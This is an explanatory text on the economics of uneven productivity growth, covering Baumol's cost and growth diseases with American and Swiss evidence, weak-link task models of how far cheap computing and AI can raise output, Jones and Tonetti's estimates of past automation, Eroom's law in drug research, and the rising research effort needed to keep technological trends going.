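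C_S = (w₀/a)e^(rt) and C_P = w₀/b

The progressive sector's unit cost stays constant because rising productivity offsets rising wages. Productivity in the stagnant sector does not rise, so its unit cost grows without limit. The ratio of the two costs, (b/a)e^(rt), is the same however fast wages grow, as long as both sectors pay the same wage. If r, the progressive sector's productivity growth rate, is 2 percent a year, the relative cost of the stagnant product doubles about every 35 years.

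Growth depends on how buyers react, and Baumol considered two cases. In one, people spend a constant fraction of their income on each product. The share of workers in each sector then stays the same, but the stagnant product becomes an ever smaller part of what the economy makes. Baumol thought something like this had happened to stately houses and handmade furniture, which had shrunk to a small luxury market.

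In the other case, people go on consuming the two products in the same proportions, either because they need the stagnant one or because the government subsidises it. Since its productivity does not rise, the stagnant sector must keep hiring to keep up. If K is the initial ratio of stagnant to progressive workers, the progressive sector's share of the workforce is

L_P/L = 1/(1 + Ke^(rt))

and the economy grows at r times that share. With r at 4 percent and equal workforces at the start, growth begins at 2 percent a year. After 50 years, only 12 percent of workers remain in the progressive sector and growth is down to 0.5 percent. It eventually approaches zero, although the progressive sector improves as fast as it ever did.

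Baumol expected retailing, higher education, hospitals and the police to follow this second path. His immediate concern was city governments, which spend most of their money on such services. He predicted that their budgets would keep rising however well cities managed them.

### When the slow sector takes over

Economists use "cost disease" for the rise in the relative price of products whose productivity grows slowly, and "growth disease" for the slowdown in overall growth as those products take a larger share of spending. Unequal productivity growth and a common wage across sectors are enough to cause the cost disease, but the growth disease also requires spending to shift toward the slow sector. If people spend constant fractions of their income on each product, a string quartet performance keeps getting more expensive relative to other products, but growth does not slow.

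The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which way spending moves. Relative spending varies with relative price to the power 1 − σ, and the fast sector's relative price falls every year by the productivity gap between the sectors, so the logarithm of the ratio of their shares changes by

(σ − 1) × (productivity growth in the fast sector − productivity growth in the slow sector)

Suppose productivity grows by 4 percent a year in one sector and not at all in the other, each sector starts with half of all spending, and σ is 0.5. The log of the ratio of fast to slow spending then falls by 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.02, a year. After 50 years it has fallen by 1, so the ratio has gone from 1 to about 0.37. The fast sector's share of spending has fallen from 50 percent to 27 percent, and growth has fallen from 2 percent a year to 27 percent of 4, or about 1.1 percent.

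| Elasticity of substitution | Fast sector's share after 50 years | Economic growth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 1.1% |
| 1 (constant spending shares) | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.5% |

People in the economy with σ at 0.5 still become much richer. After 50 years they have four times as much of the fast sector's product. They also have 46 percent more of the slow sector's product, because workers have moved into that sector. Their real income has risen 2.1-fold, whereas it would have risen 2.7-fold if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

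When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the fast sector's share grows and the economy speeds up, which Nordhaus calls cost euphoria. Kurzweil's forecast depended on this outcome, but even here growth never exceeds the fast sector's 4 percent. The falling income share of computers suggests that their elasticity is below 1, and Nordhaus later tested this again using shares of consumption. Complementary tasks inside a firm can have a similar effect on the inputs it buys.

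### American and Swiss industries

Nordhaus had already tested Baumol's theory on American industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2006, published in a journal in 2008). He asked whether prices and employment grew more slowly in industries with faster productivity growth, and what happened to those industries' output, revenue and wages. He used 67 detailed industries and repeated the tests on 14 broad groups and on 28 industries whose output statisticians can measure fairly well.

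Hartwig (2010), in "Baumol's Diseases", applied the same tests to 42 Swiss industries from 1991 to 2007 and compared the results with Nordhaus's averages. Each coefficient in the table is the difference in annual growth associated with 1 extra percentage point of productivity growth. For example, −1 in the first row would mean prices grow 1 percentage point more slowly.

| What grows | Baumol's prediction | United States (Nordhaus) | Switzerland (Hartwig) |
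|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Negative | Nearly −1 | −0.16 to −0.20 |
| Real output | Zero | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Output at current prices | Negative | About −0.2 to −0.3 (implied by the rows above) | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Employment | Negative | −0.28 to −0.34 | −0.34 to −0.35 |
| Wages | Zero | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The American results fit the cost disease closely. Wages hardly vary with an industry's productivity growth, and nearly all of a productivity gain goes to buyers through lower prices. Real output grows faster in progressive industries, though not fast enough to make up for their falling prices. This faster growth does not support the assumption that people consume everything in fixed proportions. If demand explains the whole pattern, a price coefficient near −1 and an output coefficient of about 0.7 imply an elasticity of about 0.7, below the dividing line of 1.

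Measurement errors could produce part of this pattern. If statisticians overstate an industry's price growth by 1 percentage point, they understate its output and productivity growth by the same amount, so the industry appears stagnant and expensive. Nordhaus's separate tests on well-measured industries partly guard against this. Causation may also run in the other direction, because an industry that expands for other reasons can become more productive through larger scale.

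To test for the growth disease, Nordhaus calculated what growth would have been if every industry's share of GDP had stayed at its level in a chosen year. Using later years' shares gave lower growth, so slow industries' share had grown. *Productivity growth in Europe* (Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor) puts his estimate of the drag on growth at slightly more than half a percentage point a year.

Switzerland had the cost disease, but it did not slow overall growth. Swiss GDP would have grown by 1.22 percent a year between 1990 and 2007 with 1990 industry weights, and by 1.62 percent with 2007 weights. The weight of productive industries increased because they cut their prices much less than their American counterparts did. Since wages did not rise much with productivity either, Hartwig concludes that most of the gains probably went to profits.

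Much of the Swiss result comes from banking. Financial intermediation grew from 3.8 to 9.2 percent of the economy at current prices. Although its measured productivity rose by 3.8 percent a year, its prices also rose by 3.5 percent a year. Hartwig warns that the output of banks is very hard to measure. The data also stop in 2007, a year before the Swiss government had to rescue UBS, the country's largest bank. Without finance, communications and insurance, Switzerland would have looked more like the United States, with manufacturing losing share and health care gaining it.

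Evidence from across Europe is mixed. Hennessy and colleagues report that earlier work by Hartwig on ten European countries found a slight drag on growth between 1970 and 2005. Their own study covers 16 countries from 1995 and finds none. Prices rose faster in sectors with slow productivity growth, but sector shares were broadly stable across the European Union. Measured TFP was also fairly flat in most of these countries, so fast sectors had a smaller lead and a shift away from them would have slowed growth less.

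### A smaller estimate of the American drag

*Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) extends the American record to 2019. It compares actual TFP growth with what it would have been if 63 industries had kept their average 1948–1952 shares.

| Period | TFP growth with early postwar shares (% a year) | Actual TFP growth (% a year) | Drag (points) |
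|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1959–1969 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 1969–1979 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1979–1989 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 1989–1999 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole period | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

The shift toward slow industries reduced American TFP growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year. Without it, TFP would have been 18 percent higher in 2019. The drag on labour productivity growth was smaller, at 0.16 points a year, partly because many slow-growing industries started with high output per worker and added a lot of capital per worker.

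These figures are somewhat below Nordhaus's, which range from 0.27 to 0.89 points depending on the method. Duernecker and colleagues include two more decades, in which the drag was relatively weak, and they count an hour of skilled work as more labour than an hour of unskilled work. They also compare the early industry mix with the actual mix in each year, whereas Nordhaus compared it with the final mix, which makes the estimated drag larger.

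The table also shows that shifting shares deepened the slowdown but did not cause all of it. Even with the early postwar shares, TFP growth in every decade after 1969 would have been slower than in the 1950s and 1960s. The comparison cannot show what would have happened if computing had grown into a large part of the economy, because fixed early shares give little weight to an industry that barely existed at the time.

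### Services that improved

Baumol's claim that services resist productivity growth has not always held. In 2003 the economists Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth announced that Baumol's disease had been cured. They had found that since 1995, output per worker in American services had grown about as fast as in the rest of the economy, largely because services had used information technology well.

Baumol was wrong about retailing. He acknowledged that supermarkets and self-service had raised its productivity, but thought such gains could not continue. Duernecker and colleagues find that output per skill-adjusted hour in American retailing grew by 2.1 percent a year over the postwar period, slightly faster than in the production of goods. By the same measure, productivity grew by 4.7 percent a year in broadcasting and telecommunications and by 4.5 percent in air transport. Even in the industry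 that contains the performing arts, spectator sports and museums, it grew by 1.5 percent, faster than the average for services.

Productivity in other services grew slowly or fell, as Baumol expected. It rose by 0.7 percent a year in education and 0.1 percent in hospitals and nursing homes, and it fell in restaurants. The improvement of the late 1990s did not last either. In progressive services, most of the slowdown in productivity growth came after 2000. Duernecker and colleagues compared the postwar years before and after 1983 and found that 11 service industries had moved from the progressive group to the slower one, while only 4 had moved the other way. The 22 industries that stayed in the same group accounted for nearly four-fifths of service output.

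Some of the stagnation may be a measurement error. *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement* (2025) shows that measured TFP in education and in health and social work fell substantially in Britain and Finland between 1995 and 2020. Most public services have no market price, so these figures value them by what they cost, and the paper argues that the figures can be seriously misleading. If statisticians missed improvements in schools and hospitals, productivity in the slow sectors has grown faster than measured, and the growth disease is milder than it looks.

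### Services sold to other producers

The services in Baumol's argument are sold directly to consumers, but many of the services that have expanded most, such as accounting, consulting and software support, are sold to businesses. Oulton (2001) showed in *Must the growth rate decline?* that if a stagnant industry produces only inputs for other industries, aggregate productivity growth may rise as resources move into it, the opposite of Baumol's conclusion.

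Hulten's theorem, which weights each industry's TFP growth by the ratio of its sales to GDP, explains why. Suppose an economy's only final product is cars. TFP grows by 2 percent a year among carmakers and by 0.5 percent among the accountants they hire. Carmakers' sales equal GDP, so their weight is 1 no matter how many accountants they use. If accountants' sales are 10 percent of GDP, aggregate TFP grows by 2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.05 percent. If carmakers outsource more work and accountants' sales reach 30 percent of GDP, aggregate TFP growth rises to 2.15 percent. It rises even though workers have moved into the slower industry, because each small improvement in accounting now lowers the cost of cars by more.

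The argument is logically sound but depends on two conditions, one of which is that stagnant services are sold only to producers. Consumers also buy such services, including health care and education. Hartwig cites a later model by Hiroaki Sasaki in which some services also go to consumers, and growth again declines in the long run.

The other condition is that productivity in business services rises at least a little. In official data, the TFP of these services has fallen in most of the large rich economies, so their growing weight slows growth further. Measurement error may explain part of the decline, because a consultant's output is about as hard to measure as a teacher's. Oulton's effect is therefore possible but has little support in the data.

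Another theoretical objection comes from growth models in which slow sectors gain workers while the economy grows at a constant rate. Hartwig mentions a model by Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides that adds capital to Baumol's model and can produce this result. Duernecker and colleagues point out that in many such models the constant rate depends on the units of measurement. In the example with σ at 0.5, income measured in units of the fast sector's product grows by 4 percent a year forever, because wages grow at that rate, but real GDP as statisticians calculate it slows from 2 to 1.1 percent.

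### Rising incomes and the future drag

Services could also have grown because people got richer. A family whose income doubles may buy a second television, but is more likely to spend the extra money on restaurants, university fees and medical care. Baumol allowed for this in 1967, when he wrote that demand for a stagnant product might hold up because it was insensitive to price or rose with income.

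The two causes can produce the same shift. Suppose σ is 1, so prices do not affect spending shares, but each 1 percent of income growth raises demand for slow services by 1.5 percent and demand for fast goods by 0.5 percent. When income grows by 2 percent a year, the ratio of fast to slow spending falls by 2 percent a year, as it did in the earlier example with σ at 0.5. The effect on growth is also the same, because it depends only on the shares. But a shift caused by rising income weakens as growth slows, while one caused by relative prices continues as long as the productivity gap does.

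In Duernecker and colleagues' model of the postwar American economy, services took a growing share of spending for two reasons. They are complements to goods, so their share rose with their relative price, and they are luxuries, so their share rose with income. Within services, though, they find that fast-improving and stagnant ones are substitutes. Rising incomes shift spending toward stagnant services, which are luxuries, but their rising relative price shifts it away. This fits their share of service output at current prices, which grew until the 1970s and then levelled off even as their relative price rose faster.

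When households can substitute between services, productivity growth below a certain threshold in stagnant services raises their relative price so fast that households abandon them, and their share eventually falls to zero. Stagnant services can come to dominate the economy only if their productivity grows fairly quickly, in which case economic growth does not collapse. For plausible parameter values, the model rules out Baumol's limit of zero growth.

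Their simulations forecast that structural change will slow productivity growth less in future than in the past, when it reduced TFP growth by 0.24 percentage points a year. The main reason is that most of the move out of goods has already happened. Labour productivity grew by 2.05 percent a year in goods and 1.24 percent in services over the postwar period, and goods now make up about a fifth of the economy. At those rates, overall labour productivity would grow by about 1.4 percent a year with today's mix and 1.24 percent if goods disappeared altogether, so the remaining shift could lower growth by only about 0.16 points in total.

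Within services, productivity grew by only 0.33 percent a year in stagnant industries and by 2.35 percent in progressive ones. If the stagnant industries came to dominate the economy, aggregate growth would fall to the lower rate. The forecast that they won't depends on households' willingness to replace one kind of service with another. Duernecker and colleagues support this willingness with American household budget data, but insurers and governments pay for much of the country's health care and education, and an ageing population will need more care whatever it costs.

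## Complementary tasks and the limits of cheap computing

Baumol's argument concerns the products people buy, but a similar limit applies to cheap computing inside the firms that make them. To sell phones, a company has to design them, manufacture them, market them and deal with unhappy customers, and faster computers help with some of these tasks much more than with others. Tasks are weak links if production needs all of them, because the scarcest ones then limit total output.

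### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, a cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the entire space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the shuttle launched in record cold, which made the seals brittle enough to leak.

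In Kremer's model, a product takes n tasks, and qᵢ is the share of its value that survives task i:

output = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If workers perform each of ten tasks at 95 percent quality, the product has only 60 percent of its full value. Perfecting one task raises this to 63 percent, and further progress in that task adds nothing.

A better tool is also worth more to a firm that does everything else well. Suppose software raises the quality of one of ten tasks from 50 to 100 percent. This adds nearly a third of the product's full value if the other nine tasks are at 95 percent, but only 7 percent if they are at 80 percent.

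Kremer's model is about mistakes, so quality cannot exceed 100 percent. The number of calculations a firm can do has no such limit and could grow a millionfold. To study the effects of that growth, economists need a model in which the quantity of each task matters.

### Machines, people and tasks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used such a model in 2019 to study artificial intelligence as a form of automation, and Jones and Tonetti have since extended it. In its simplest form, output depends on the amount Yᵢ that the firm does of each task:

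Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one of them.

With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). An insurer that does 10 units of calculation and 10 units of inspecting damaged houses produces 5 units of insurance. Doubling the calculation raises output to 6.7. The tenth doubling adds only 0.01, and output stays below 10 unless the inspectors do more. Although computing power grows exponentially throughout, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few doublings.

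In Jones's example from research, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. A clerk who earns $25 an hour and checks 100 invoices an hour costs 25 cents per invoice. Software that costs $5 an hour matches that once it can check 20 invoices an hour. Switching at that point saves the firm nothing. If the software's speed then doubles every two years, its cost per invoice falls below 1 cent within ten years, while the clerk's would still be 25 cents. The firm benefits from automating the task because the software keeps improving after the switch.

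In this model, a faster chip improves only the tasks that computers already do. It can raise the pay of people who do the other tasks, because their work becomes the scarce input. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the parts of their job other than reading scans.

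### If some tasks became free

The same production function shows how much an economy could gain if some of its tasks became infinitely productive. Let X be the amount of those tasks and N the amount of all others, with a and b as constants:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = aX^((σ−1)/σ) + bN^((σ−1)/σ)

In competitive markets, each term's fraction of the total equals that group's share of costs. If the first group's share is s, the second term equals (1 − s)Y^((σ−1)/σ). Now let X become infinite. Its exponent is negative when σ is below 1, so the first term disappears and only the second remains:

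(new Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × (old Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With software's share at 2 percent and σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 0.9 percent. They also consider all cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, and assume that it earns a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or 1.19. (Their draft prints 1.18.)

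| Elasticity between tasks | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive labour (s = one-third) | Cognitive labour (s = one-half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 |
| 0.99 | 7.4 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁹ |

Conversable Economist reports a 19 percent gain from Jones's published article, where cognitive labour has a share of one-half. The formula gives that result when the elasticity is 0.2.

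The gains become enormous as σ approaches 1, because the exponent σ/(1−σ) grows without limit. But the astronomical numbers at the bottom of the table result largely from assuming an infinite productivity gain. At σ = 1, making a group of tasks g times as productive multiplies output by g^s. A millionfold improvement would raise GDP by 32 percent if it occurred in software, but a hundredfold if it occurred in cognitive labour with a share of one-third. A higher elasticity therefore matters much more when the share is large.

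These are one-time gains in the level of output. If they raised GDP by 19 percent over ten years, annual growth would be about 1.8 percentage points higher during that decade, nearly double its usual rate, and would then fall back. Spread over thirty years, the same gain would add about 0.6 points a year.

The calculation also holds the amount of all other work fixed, as if the accountants and programmers whom machines replaced did nothing afterwards. If all the resources that had gone into the automated tasks moved to the remaining ones and were equally productive there, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)). For cognitive labour with a share of one-third and σ at 0.3, that is a gain of 78 percent instead of 19. Few programmers could immediately become equally productive electricians, so the true gain probably lies between the two figures. For software, even full reallocation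 would raise output by only about 3 percent.

Jones compares production to a chain of 20 links, 17 of which become infinitely strong. If all 20 tasks cost the same and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold without any reallocation. That is about as much as in 40 years of ordinary growth, but it is small given that productivity has become infinite in 85 percent of the economy.

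### How easily capital replaces labour

Economists rarely observe the elasticity between tasks directly. They have many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, and the three studies that Jones and Tonetti rely on all put it below 1.

Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) combined more than 3,000 published estimates, which averaged 0.9. After correcting for journals' preference for certain results and for problems with common methods, they arrived at 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) found values from 0.5 to 0.7 using data on individual American factories, accounting for both changes within factories and customers moving between them. Alwyn Young (2025) estimated 0.4 to 0.5 from a model that also includes the materials and services that industries buy from each other.

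The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates for capital and labour. When wages rise, a firm can rely a little more on the tasks that machines already do, or it can give machines new tasks. The elasticity between tasks covers only the first response, while the estimates can include both. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits. They used 0.5 in their January 2026 draft and 0.3 in the March draft.

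One objection is that firms reorganise around a cheap input if they have enough time. A bank with cheap computers can close its branches and serve customers online, rather than just give each teller a faster machine. An estimate based on how firms respond over a few years would miss much of this, and long-run substitution could be considerably higher. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared countries over several decades and estimated an elasticity of about 1.25, although Gechert and colleagues consider cross-country comparisons one reason published estimates are too high.

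The rise in capital's share of income also gives the objection some support. If tasks are complements and machines keep doing the same ones, better machines should reduce that share, but in American private business it rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. Higher profits may explain part of the rise, because the statistics count them as capital income. Any rise that profits don't explain means that either long-run substitution is strong or firms kept giving machines new tasks.

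Jones and Tonetti take the second view in their model, where the bank's move online counts as automating tasks that tellers used to do. This makes the disagreement smaller than it seems, because the infinite-productivity formula assumes a fixed list of automated tasks and so describes an economy that does not reorganise. Over several decades, growth also depends on how quickly firms automate more tasks. Firms have not reorganised fast enough to stop computers' share of income from falling since 2000.

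### What automation contributed from 1950 to 2023

Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. The figures below are from Version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, except where noted. They start by dividing TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = b + (capital share) × (m − h)

Here m is the growth of machines' productivity in the tasks they do, and h is the growth of people's productivity in theirs. The baseline, b, is h plus any TFP growth from other sources, such as moving resources to better firms. In private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and the capital share averaged 35 percent. The remaining unknowns are b and the machines' lead, m − h.

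To estimate b, they use output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3 percent a year. Part of this growth came from automation, because people who give up some tasks can concentrate on the rest. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the concentration adds at least x/(1−σ), so

b ≤ 2.3 − x/(1−σ)

This step assumes that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people were still doing. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long division, so a company that automates its arithmetic can save a lot of labour.

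The remaining unknown is x, the automation rate. No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used a language model, OpenAI's Deep Research, to estimate this. For each industry, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. The slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) list Google's Gemini as a check.

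By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They took on an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate was fairly stable and slowed slightly after 2000. If this is right, growth was steady partly because work did not move to machines any faster even as the cost of computing collapsed.

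With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, the baseline is at most −0.1 percent a year, so machines' productivity must have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gap was at least 3.2 percentage points in every industry studied.

A baseline near zero implies that people hardly improved at their tasks in 73 years, unless other changes made the economy less efficient. This is less surprising given that the TFP figures already exclude gains from better education. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today, working without a computer, would probably be only slightly better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate of 1950.

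They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen from 35 percent to almost zero, and the machines' lead would have applied to a shrinking part of the economy. TFP growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage points a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent. Over the whole period, TFP would have risen by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent.

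| Sector | TFP growth (% a year) | Machines' lead, at least (points) | TFP growth lost without new automation, at least | Machines' lead if the automation rate is halved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% | 0.1 |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% | 0.7 |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% | 1.4 |
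| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% | −1.0 |

Individual industries lose less than private business as a whole, mainly because most of their records start in 1987, which left less time for losses to accumulate. Agriculture's records start in 1950, but it had a high capital share and the smallest lead for machines.

The results are moderately sensitive to the elasticity. With σ at 0.1, the machines' lead in private business is at least 2.2 points and the loss is at least 57 percent. With σ at 0.5, the lead is 6.2 points and the loss is 134 percent, so TFP would have fallen without new automation. Jones and Tonetti released Version 0.5 of the paper in May 2026. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post, gives the paper's elasticity as 0.2. With that value and the March data, the loss would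 be about 70 percent.

The automation rate matters far more. If the true rate was half the language model's estimate, the baseline in private business could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, nearly all of TFP growth. The guaranteed lead for machines would shrink to 0.1 points, and the March draft gives no figure for the corresponding loss. A lead that small, multiplied by a capital share of at most 42 percent, would account for only a few percent of TFP growth. The January draft, which used a higher elasticity, still found a lead of 1.2 points and a loss of 45 percent after halving the rate, so the lower elasticity has made the main result more fragile.

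These are minimum values, so machines' true lead could be larger. But an error of that size in the automation rate is easy to imagine. A language model has to estimate, for example, what fraction of American warehouse work machines did in 1957, from sources that contain no measurements of it. The list also leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. If new human tasks kept appearing, the share of all tasks done by machines rose more slowly than the list suggests. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and in January they described it as the key weak link in their results.

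The logic of the 1950 experiment is stronger than the 87 percent figure because it does not depend on the exact automation rate. If tasks are complements, improving the same machines forever cannot sustain growth. Bayesian Investor disputes whether past automation rates are a guide to the future, arguing that AI systems that learn many kinds of work have broken the old trend and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show the break. Bayesian Investor also points out that slow human improvement stops mattering once robots can do the remaining tasks, though energy and other physical inputs could still limit output.

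### Cheap sequencing and expensive drugs

Drug research is a test of weak links outside computing. To find a new drug, researchers choose a biological target, make and screen compounds, test the best ones in animals and then run years of trials in people. DNA sequencing mainly helps them choose the target. If sequencing made up 1 percent of research costs and σ were 0.3, making it free would raise the output of new drugs by only about 0.4 percent, unless it also made the other stages more successful.

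*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. The paper called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same decades, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the number of new compounds a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s.

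Most drug candidates still fail in human trials, often because results in cells and animals do not carry over to patients. Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled this problem in 2016, using the correlation between a laboratory test's results and a drug's performance in people. In their model, raising that correlation by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten times as many compounds, and sometimes a hundred times as many. Cheaper screening without better tests mostly gave companies more candidates that would later fail.

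Weak links can explain why better tools failed to make drug discovery much cheaper, but not why it became more expensive. Scannell and colleagues pointed to other causes for the increase. A new drug has to improve on all the successful older ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal, and companies tended to add staff and spending, hoping to stay ahead of competitors.

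The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's law* (2020), which Scannell co-wrote, reported that new drugs per dollar had begun to rise. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and an average of about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, which often require smaller trials, so the count probably overstates the overall improvement in drug research.

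Cheap sequencing may have contributed by helping companies choose better targets. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drug programmes with support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval as those without it. The programmes may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a cheap input can eventually strengthen a weak link elsewhere in the process. So far the effect has been limited. Approvals have levelled off since 2018 while research spending has kept growing, so the recovery in drugs per dollar has probably stalled.

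## The rising research effort behind steady trends

Progress has also become more expensive in fields other than drug research. Many economists think that exponential trends in technology last only because companies and governments keep expanding the research behind them. On this view, neither the fall in computing costs nor the 2 percent growth in income would have continued with a fixed number of researchers.

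### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this view on chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. They define

research productivity = growth rate of the outcome / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. It is the number of these workers the money could hire if all of it went to pay, although laboratories also spend some on equipment. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research when a scientist earns $20,000. The industry has 1,000 effective researchers, and it still has 1,000 if spending and pay both quadruple.

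If research productivity is constant, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. This has not happened with computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned chips. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting the industry's research give factors from 8 to 26.

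This result contradicts the feedback in Kurzweil's model, where knowledge grows in proportion to the product of research spending and computing power. Under that model, an 18-fold increase in research spending would have shortened the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

The table gives results from the 2017 working-paper version of the study. For crops, effort includes research on seeds and on protection from pests and weeds. For diseases, the outcome is years of life saved, and effort is the number of publications reporting clinical trials.

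| Outcome | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell by a factor of 18 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | Fell by a factor of 12 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | Fell by a factor of 5.8 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | Fell by a factor of 3.8 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose by a factor of about 1.7 |
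| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell by a factor of 5 |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | Fell by a factor of 4.8 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell by a factor of 25 |
| TFP, whole economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell by a factor of 41 |

Cotton is the exception to the decline in research productivity, and even its productivity fell when Bloom and colleagues counted only research on seeds. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can become easier for a while. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain associated with each trial publication dropped from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people to just over 1.

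For the economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. At that rate, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

### Why constant growth needs more researchers

Jones had proposed an explanation in 1995, building on Paul Romer's theory that growth comes from ideas. One more computer helps one worker, but one new spreadsheet program can help every worker who has a computer. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, A, which grows according to

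(dA/dt)/A = αSA^(−β)

S is the effective number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder further growth becomes as ideas accumulate. Research productivity is αA^(−β). In Romer's original model β is zero, so a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at a constant rate forever. In Jones's model β is positive, so research productivity falls as A rises.

Suppose A grows at a constant rate g. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant as well. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg, so S has to grow at exactly that rate to make up for it:

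growth rate of S = βg, or g = (growth rate of S)/β

The model is called semi-endogenous because research drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, which ultimately depends on population.

The equation also shows how a technology can improve so much faster than the economy. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 percent a year, and dividing that by 0.2 gives 35 percent, the annual growth rate of chip density. For the economy, 5 percent annual growth in research effort sustains only about 1.5 percent annual growth in TFP. Chips quickly became harder to improve because the industry expanded its research so much, probably because nearly every other industry wanted better chips.

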